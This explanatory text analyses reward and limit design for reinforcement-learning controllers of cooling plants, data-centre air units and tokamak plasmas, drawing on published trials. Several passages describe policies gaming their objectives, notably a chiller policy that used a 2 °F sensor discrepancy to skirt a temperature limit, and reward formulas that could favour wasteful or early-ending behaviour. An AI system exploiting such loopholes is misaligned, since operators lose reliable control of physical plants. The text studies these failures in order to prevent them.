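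The predictions cover only 15 minutes, with no discounting, partly because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand than a discount factor. Any energy use that an action causes after those 15 minutes isn't counted, so the policy could look efficient by letting the water warm up and postponing the extra cooling. The limit on water temperature restricts this, and the live trials measured whole days, so most of the postponed energy use would have shown up in the results.

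### Problems during the trials

The most serious problem was that the networks' predictions did not depend on the actions. The existing rules always responded to the same conditions in the same way, so the historical data contained little variation in the actions, and a network could predict well from the measurements alone. This would have made the filter useless, because if the predicted temperature is the same for every candidate action, the filter keeps them all or discards them all.

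Luo and colleagues detected the problem by changing one action at a time and comparing the change in the prediction with what engineers expected. For instance, running a second chiller should increase energy use at low demand and reduce it at high demand. To fix the problem, they cut the networks' inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. They also trained only on data from the learned policy, although they had about ten times as much from the existing rules. These changes sometimes increased ordinary prediction error, which the researchers accepted because the networks captured the effects of the actions better.

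Specifying the limits was also difficult. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other values. Sometimes the limits conflicted and the filter rejected every candidate, so the team had to find the conflicting limits and work with Trane to correct them.

Other limits were stricter than the plant needed. Several times, the team noticed that the existing rule-based controller had taken an action that the policy would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team worked with Trane to relax these as well. Because the limits were kept out of the reward, the staff didn't have to set penalties for breaking them, but they still had to specify 83 limits precisely.

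Some decisions had effects that lasted much longer than 15 minutes. A chiller may switch on and off at most once every two hours, so before switching one off, the controller has to determine whether the others can meet demand for that long. The team used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers. It also excluded the order in which chillers start from the networks' decisions, because that order can change only every few weeks. The networks chose everything else.

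The plants also have two operating modes. In cold weather, they can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors, and different actions and limits then apply. The policy always produces settings for both modes, and the plant uses only those that apply.

Faulty sensors caused a subtler problem. Some were stuck, some drifted, and some used different units from the limits the program compared them with. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45 °F.

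Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement because the existing rules would have overcooled the water. They are right if the main sensor is accurate. But if the chiller's sensor is the accurate one, the water is 2 °F too warm, and the policy has used a faulty sensor to get around the limit. The policy would act the same way in both cases, so someone has to check the sensor behind each limit.

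### Savings of 9% and 13%

At each site, the learned policy and Trane's rules controlled cooling on alternate days for about three months. The team excluded the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's actions would not affect the other's results. It then compared the two controllers during hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and averaged the differences, weighting each combination of temperature and demand by how often it occurred.

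The policy used about 9% less energy than the existing rules at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. It kept the 24 measured quantities within their limits most of the time, about as often as the existing rules did. It saved energy partly by running the cooling towers harder. The colder water saved more energy in the chillers than the extra energy the towers used.

Switching controllers every day is a strong design because both face nearly the same weather and equipment wear. However, the trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the policy saved less when it was hot and demand was high. Savings over a full year could therefore be lower where summers are long and hot.

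The hand-written rules for the number of chillers may also account for some of the savings, since chillers use the most power. The trials were too short to test each part of the system separately.

### The reward in DeepMind's simulator

In the same year, Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, described a simulator that DeepMind had built for such plants. It handles limits differently. Exceeding a soft limit subtracts from the reward, and exceeding a hard limit ends the episode. The reward for power use is

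r = 1/(W/α + 1)

where W is the plant's power and α is about 1,000 kW. The reward is 1 at zero power, 0.5 at 1,000 kW and 0.25 at 3,000 kW. If α were 1 kW, the reward would be close to zero across almost the whole range, and the learner could hardly distinguish an efficient plant from a wasteful one.

Positive rewards suit a simulator that ends an episode when the policy breaks a hard limit, because the policy then loses the reward it would have earned by continuing. With the negative reward used in the live plants, the policy could gain by breaking a limit early to avoid further negative reward, like the packing robot that dropped its item.

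With this formula, though, a policy can earn more reward while using more energy, because cutting the power by a given amount adds more reward than raising it by the same amount takes away. A plant that runs at 1,000 kW for two steps earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A plant that switches off for one step and runs at 3,000 kW in the next earns 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, although it has used 50% more energy. Chervonyi and colleagues don't report a policy that exploited this, and a rule against frequent chiller starts would help prevent it. For a plant that never exceeds 3,000 kW, a simpler fix is to use 1 − W/3,000, which also stays between 0 and 1 but always ranks policies by total energy.

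In the simplest task, which has no limits, the best policy is to run no chillers. In a harder task, the policy has to keep the supply water within a temperature range, and choosing zero or three chillers ends the episode. Only one of three learning algorithms found the best policy for this task. All the limits in the published tasks are hard, so here too the designers did not have to set a penalty for breaking a soft limit.

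### What the filter leaves undecided

The live system doesn't need a penalty for each violation, but someone still has to choose the margin and so decide how much risk to accept, much as they would when setting an indifference point. With a margin of one standard deviation and normally distributed errors, a candidate that barely passes the filter has about a 16% chance of breaking the limit. A margin of two standard deviations would reduce this to about 2%, but the filter would discard more low-cost actions.

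The real risk may be higher, because the margin measures only how much the networks' predictions differ. If the training data for all ten contains no heat wave, their predictions during one may be similar but wrong.

Searching through so many candidates makes this worse. Suppose 30,000 of the 100,000 candidates would break a limit and the filter wrongly passes 1% of them. Those 300 are probably among the candidates that use the least energy, since warmer water takes less energy to produce. The program picks the candidate with the lowest energy use, so its chance of picking one of the 300 could be far higher than 1%.

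The filter also can't identify the least harmful action when every candidate fails. It discards an action predicted to exceed the limit by 0.2 °F just as it discards one predicted to exceed it by 5 °F, whereas a penalty that grows with the violation would favour the first. When every candidate fails, or when the policy breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance, the live system returns control to the existing rules until an operator flips a switch to let the policy take over again. This fallback is sensible for a plant that already has a working controller, but on a very hot day the existing rules may break the limit too.

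An engineer could add a rule that picks the candidate with the smallest violation. This is easy with one limited quantity, but with 24 the rule has to compare a degree of temperature with a shortfall in water flow, which again requires a weight for each kind of violation. Ranking the limits by importance would avoid most of this weighting, and plant staff may find a ranking easier to provide than weights.

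Designers can also build ranking into a reward. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, Musgrave and Bhattacharjee (2025) used a "priority reward function" to enforce limits on an Australian university's chillers. They report savings of up to 28% with minimal violations, based on models fitted to the university's equipment and past demand.

### A data centre that priced its temperature limits

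A later system on a working site put its temperature limits in the reward and still kept to them. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The policy learned from 15 to 20 months of past records and set each unit's fan speed and water valve. The reward subtracts four weighted terms from a constant, two for fan speed and valve opening and two for air temperatures. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, the temperature term is

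ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

where T is the temperature in °C and 25 °C is the limit. This is about 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.69 at the limit and 2.1 at 27 °C, so the penalty starts to rise before the air reaches the limit.

Zhan and colleagues set each weight to 1 divided by the average of its term in the past records, so that every weighted term averaged 1. This makes the penalty stricter in a plant that has run cautiously. If every sensor had stayed at 22 °C, the weighted penalty would average 1 at that temperature but rise to about 14 at the 25 °C limit. Turning off all the fans and closing all the valves would reduce the weighted fan and valve terms by only about 2 in total on average, so letting the whole room reach 25 °C would lower the reward.

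(This assumes that the formula uses degrees. The team also rescaled its temperatures to lie between about 0 and 1 for training. If the reward used those values, the penalty at the limit would be only 6% higher than at 22 °C.)

The penalty is weaker against a single hot spot because it is summed over all the sensors. If one of 30 sensors were at the limit and the rest were at 22 °C, the penalty would rise by less than half a point, and a reduction in fan speed might outweigh that increase. A filter with a separate limit for each sensor would prevent this trade-off.

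In more than 2,000 hours of operation, the policy caused no violations. Relative to the servers' consumption, the cooling units used 14–21% less energy than under the existing PID controllers. The largest savings come from comparing the policy's runs in October and November with PID runs in May, so the season may have contributed. Tests that switched from one controller to the other within a day or two also showed clear savings. The savings cover only the air-cooling units, not the plant that chills their water, although the water's temperature and the pumps' speed stayed about the same.

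On a small test site with 22 servers, the team multiplied the weight on the aisle temperature by 5 and by 10. Every policy stayed within the limit during its six-hour tests, and energy use changed little and in no consistent direction. An exact weight therefore seems unnecessary when a plant can save most of the available energy without approaching its limits. The weight would matter more where the best settings lie at a limit, as in the penicillin reactor. The learning method also matters, because two other learned controllers on the same test site saved energy partly by letting the aisle get too warm.

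### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some evidence still supports correcting the policy's actions. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a study in which a controller first imitated existing behaviour and then had its unsafe actions corrected. This controller had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on reward shaping, and still saved substantial power. Because it used both imitation and correction, the correction may not explain all of the improvement.

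In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) designed a policy that sets the chilled-water valves of a hotel's cooling units. The reward weights comfort at 0.4 and energy at 0.6, so the policy can trade comfort for energy savings. They considered adding a bonus for using less energy than a target, but left it out because the policy would then earn reward for closing a valve while comfort collapsed.

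The comfort penalty stops growing once the room is 2 °C from its target temperature, so the policy loses at most 0.4 points per step even when the room is 10 °C too hot. Any energy bonus above 0.4 points would make it worthwhile to stop cooling the room. Removing the bonus helps, but the policy can still gain by cutting energy use to the energy target, and overheating beyond 2 °C still adds no penalty. A comfort penalty that kept growing would address this more directly.

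Ali and colleagues keep some limits outside the learned parts. A fixed program prevents the valve from moving more than 10 percentage points every five minutes, and takes control from the policy if the measured violation rate reaches 60%. The first rule protects the valve from sudden movements, but it doesn't limit the room's temperature. The second rule allows a lot of discomfort before it takes effect.

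The policy has run since September 2026 on 104 units in *shadow mode*, which records its choices without carrying them out. For one type of unit, its choices switched between extreme valve positions. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, proposes testing on a small physical cooling system, then a similar stage, then live control. Shadow mode can reveal strange commands safely, but it can't show whether the rooms would have stayed comfortable, because the old controller is still moving the valves.

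Results from live systems are still uncommon. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), an earlier review found that only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had applied the method in a real building. Savings figures are also hard to compare. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the double-digit savings reported for data centres may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve. At the hotel, Ali and colleagues can't yet calculate savings, partly because the energy meter needs repair.

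## Holding a fusion plasma in shape

A fusion plasma can go out of control in a few thousandths of a second, while cooling water takes minutes to get too warm. Researchers hold the plasma in a *tokamak*, which Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) describes as a doughnut-shaped vacuum surrounded by magnetic coils. The coils have to keep the plasma away from the walls and give it the right shape.

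In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator and ran them unchanged on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller starts the plasma. The policy then takes over, and 10,000 times a second it reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils. Its targets include the current through the plasma and 32 points on the plasma's outline.

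A vertically stretched plasma holds its heat better but is unstable. In the most stretched shape the team reported, the instability grew at a rate of 1,400 per second, which turns a 1 mm displacement into 1 cm in about 1.6 milliseconds, or 16 control steps. If the policy doesn't stop the movement, the discharge ends in a *disruption*, which can damage the machine. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that 95 of 251 discharges on a Chinese tokamak ended in disruptions, and that vertical displacement caused 77% of those disruptions.

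### Turning errors into scores

The first TCV policies worked, but they were less accurate than the team wanted. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, tried to improve them by changing the reward. For each aim, the designer chooses a "good" error and a "bad" one. The program then converts the actual error into a score:

score = 2/(1 + 19ᵘ), where u = (error − good)/(bad − good)

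An error at the good value scores 1, and so does any smaller error. An error at the bad value scores 0.1, and larger errors approach 0. The original reward for shape used 0.5 cm as good and 5 cm as bad, and the tighter one used 0 and 2.5 cm:

| Shape error | Original score | Tighter score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
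| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |

Scores between 0 and 1 let a designer combine errors in centimetres with errors in kiloamperes, but the choice of good and bad values still determines how much each error counts relative to the other. If the bad values were 5 cm for shape and 20 kA for current, a 5 cm shape error and a 20 kA current error would get the same score.

### Leaning towards the worst score

The program combines the scores x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, into one reward:

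(w₁x₁e^(αx₁) + w₂x₂e^(αx₂) + …) / (w₁e^(αx₁) + w₂e^(αx₂) + …)

When α is negative, low scores count for more. Take scores of 0.9 for current and 0.2 for shape, with equal weights and α = −5. The exponentials are e^(−4.5) ≈ 0.011 and e^(−1) ≈ 0.368, so the reward is

(0.9 × 0.011 + 0.2 × 0.368)/(0.011 + 0.368) ≈ 0.22

A plain average would give 0.55. The table compares this formula with two others that newer tokamak controllers use:

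| Combination | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Leaning to the worst, α = −5 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The average gives a higher reward to a plasma with an excellent current and a poor shape than to one that is mediocre at both. The other two formulas give the mediocre one a higher reward. Their reward stays near 0.2 until the shape improves, however accurate the current is, unlike the packaging line's weighted sum.

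The last column shows that the reward drops slightly when the better score rises from 0.9 to 1.0. With α = −5, raising any score that is more than 0.2 above the combined value lowers the reward. If the score for the current fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the reward would rise from 0.22 to 0.25. Tracey and colleagues warn that a strongly negative α removes the incentive to improve the other aims, but the formula can reverse that incentive. Using the product of the scores, or the lowest score, avoids this.

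### What the tighter scores did in simulation

The team first tested the tighter shape score on a simple task, in which the policy only had to maintain the plasma it was given. Across five training runs, the average shape error fell 65%, from 0.567 to 0.201 cm, and control of the current became no less accurate. The original score leaves little to gain from reducing the error this far, since an error of 0.567 cm already earns about 0.98.

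Tightening the score gradually during training did not clearly help. The team lowered the bad value from 10 cm to 2.5 cm over six million updates, and the error ended at 0.490 cm. The likely reason is that the learner's estimates of future reward lagged behind the changing formula. Knox and colleagues' proposal to raise a failure penalty gradually could have the same problem.

A harder task was the *snowflake*, a shape that spreads the plasma's exhaust over more places on the wall. It has two *X-points*, where the magnetic boundary crosses itself, and the policy has to bring them close together. The team tightened only the X-point score:

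| Training | X-point error | Shape error | Current error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.67 cm | 1.12 cm | 0.85% |
| Original reward, longer training | 0.54 cm | 0.72 cm | 0.50% |
| Original reward, then tighter score | 0.29 cm | 0.85 cm | 0.72% |
| Tighter score from the start | 1.20 cm | 4.54 cm | 6.14% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because both policies had extra training. The tighter score cut the X-point error by almost half, while the shape error rose by 17% and the current error by 43%. Those increases could be due to chance, but they would also be expected if the policy gave up some accuracy in shape and current to place the X-points better.

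Starting with the strict score usually failed because the policy rarely got the second X-point close to its target. An X-point 10 cm off scores about 0.00002, and moving it 1 cm closer barely changes the score. The formula that combines the scores makes this worse because it can lower the reward when the shape improves. With equal weights and α = −5, if the X-point score is stuck at 0.01, raising the shape score from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the reward from 0.049 to 0.025. Training with a forgiving reward first and a strict one later avoids the problem. In the simple task, the plasma started where it was supposed to stay, so the strict reward worked from the beginning.

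### Shaping without a guarantee

Tracey and colleagues call these changes reward shaping, but the changes alter the objective itself, unlike potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. They argue that many values for good and bad should in theory lead to nearly the same best policy, because a smaller error never scores lower, and that the differences arise mainly during learning.

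That holds for one error at one moment, but a return adds up scores over time. Suppose one policy keeps the shape error at 0.5 cm and another alternates between 0 and 1 cm, so both have the same average error. Under the original score, the steady policy averages 1.00 and the alternating one 0.92. The tighter score lowers these averages to 0.71 and 0.74, so the alternating policy now ranks higher. A designer who tightens a score therefore has to check the new policy's behaviour, including its steadiness, as if the task had changed.

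### On the real machine

On TCV, the tighter shape score did not bring the improvement that the simulator had predicted:

| Controller | Simulated shape error | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Older controller | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Original reward, updated training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Tighter reward, updated training software | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

Each figure for TCV comes from a single discharge, and Degrave and colleagues report that the software that reconstructs the plasma's outline typically agrees with the visible boundary only to within about 1 cm. A difference of 0.16 cm is therefore weak evidence that the tighter reward did harm, but nothing suggests that it helped. The error began low and grew during the discharge. The team suspects that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precise policy performed worse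 under those conditions. When the real error is almost five times the simulated one, tightening the reward further is probably wasted effort.

The snowflake result is more encouraging, at least for accuracy. The average X-point error on TCV fell from 3.66 cm with the 2022 controller to 1.74 cm with the tighter reward. (The paper reports a 59.7% reduction, but its figures give 52%.) The shape error rose by about 8%.

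However, the vertical oscillations grew until the plasma disrupted, 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. The 1.74 cm figure covers only the time before the policy lost control, so it doesn't reflect the disruption. One discharge isn't enough to tell whether the tighter reward contributed to the disruption. An engineer comparing two such policies should report how long each kept control as well as how accurate it was.

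### Undesirable states and early endings

Degrave and colleagues had already combined scores between 0 and 1 in the original controller, using either a formula that gives the most weight to the worst score or a geometric mean. They scaled the total so that a perfect second of control earns 100 points, or 0.01 per step. If the plasma reaches a forbidden state, the episode ends with a large negative reward. Ordinary rewards are never negative, so the agent gains nothing by ending an episode early.

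The discount factor of 0.99 affects how well this penalty works. Perfect control forever is worth only 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 point after discounting, so a penalty of 5 would outweigh anything the policy could gain. The discounted penalty is still about 1.8 points 10 milliseconds before the failure, but only 0.03 points 50 milliseconds before. The policy can therefore learn to respond in time to a vertical instability that grows in about a millisecond, but it may respond too late if a coil's current creeps towards its limit over half a second.

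Some of the team's conditions for ending an episode enforce the machine's operating limits, such as the maximum coil current. Others keep the policy out of states the simulator represents poorly, even if those states would do no harm on TCV.

The team used a similar method to deal with a fault in the power supplies. When a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low, the supply can get stuck at zero current. The team's simple model of the power supplies leaves out this fault, so they added a reward term that marks currents near zero as undesirable, even though zero current isn't harmful in itself. The policy learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current.

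When the reward covered only the plasma's position and current, the policy also made its task easier by producing a rounder plasma, which removed the vertical instability. This was a sensible solution, but a stretched plasma retains heat better, and a physicist who wanted that would have had to include the shape in the reward.

None of this guarantees that the policy avoids disruptions. Degrave and colleagues recommend a simpler backup controller or an interlock for any tokamak that can't tolerate disruptions. PACMAN, a recent Princeton framework, keeps people in charge of the goals while software makes the split-second decisions. Hale (2026) reports in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* that it has run in five experiments on a real fusion device.

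### Newer controllers and their rewards

The same kind of reward has since worked on a second machine. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) scored position errors in the plasma's outline, centre and X-point, with 0 cm as good and 8 cm as bad, and combined the scores with α = −5. A training episode ended when the plasma was more than 16 cm off target.

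In 11 discharges on DIII-D, a US tokamak, the plasma's outline was mostly within 1.2 cm of its target on average and its centre within 0.7 cm, but the X-point was typically about 4 cm off vertically. The X-point was this far off even though the reward gave more weight to the worst-met target throughout training. Its position depends on currents at the plasma's edge, which the team did not control in training, and a reward can correct only errors that appear in the simulator.

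Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, used a reward that was a plain average of three scores, for the plasma's current, horizontal position and vertical position. The policy controlled a real plasma for 650 milliseconds, while a fast PID loop handled the vertical stabilising coils. The average horizontal error was 0.5 cm, compared with 1.6 cm in a discharge under PID alone. The average current error was about the same in both discharges, but the largest current error was 32 kA, up from 19 kA under PID alone. With a plain average, a better position score can offset a worse current score, but two discharges aren't enough to show that this caused the larger error.

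The policy also left some of the plasma-shaping coils almost idle because the reward included no target for shape. It relied more on one pair of positioning coils and less on another, which the team warns may reduce vertical stability in more demanding plasmas. Giving the worst score more weight would not have prevented this, because the reward had no score for stability. The team wants to add one.

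Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy on a simulated tokamak the size of ITER, the large international machine. The reward multiplies a score for the plasma's stored energy by a score for its *safety factor*, which describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the doughnut-shaped plasma. A failed step earns −1. The policy brought both quantities within 5% of their targets in 85 of 100 tests.

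In most of the other tests, the heating power and plasma current had reached their limits, and the policy kept the energy close to target at the expense of the safety factor. The researchers trace this to how the reward scales the two errors. The score falls to 0.1 at the "bad" value, which is an error of 200 megajoules for the energy and 2.0 for the safety factor. If the targets are 400 megajoules and 3.0, a 5% error is 20 megajoules or 0.15. These score 0.85 and 0.89, so the policy loses more for the energy error. The two bad values therefore favoured energy, although nobody had set a weight to do so.

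Xing and colleagues trained a policy to control only the plasma's vertical position on EXL-50U. The reward is the decrease in the plasma's distance from its target since the last step, as in the polymer reactor, and uses no scores. Training episodes end when the distance reaches 5 cm. In seven representative discharges, the real plasma stayed within about 1 to 5 mm of its target on average, comparable to PID. The policy also used less coil voltage than PID, even though the reward had no term for it.

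In a simulated test on a discharge not used in training, the policy settled with a small lasting offset. The team corrected this without having to change the reward. They added a term based on the accumulated error, like the integral part of a PID controller, which cut the time-weighted error by 78%. The TCV team also kept its reward unchanged, and reduced a lasting error in the plasma current by giving its policy the average error so far as an extra input.
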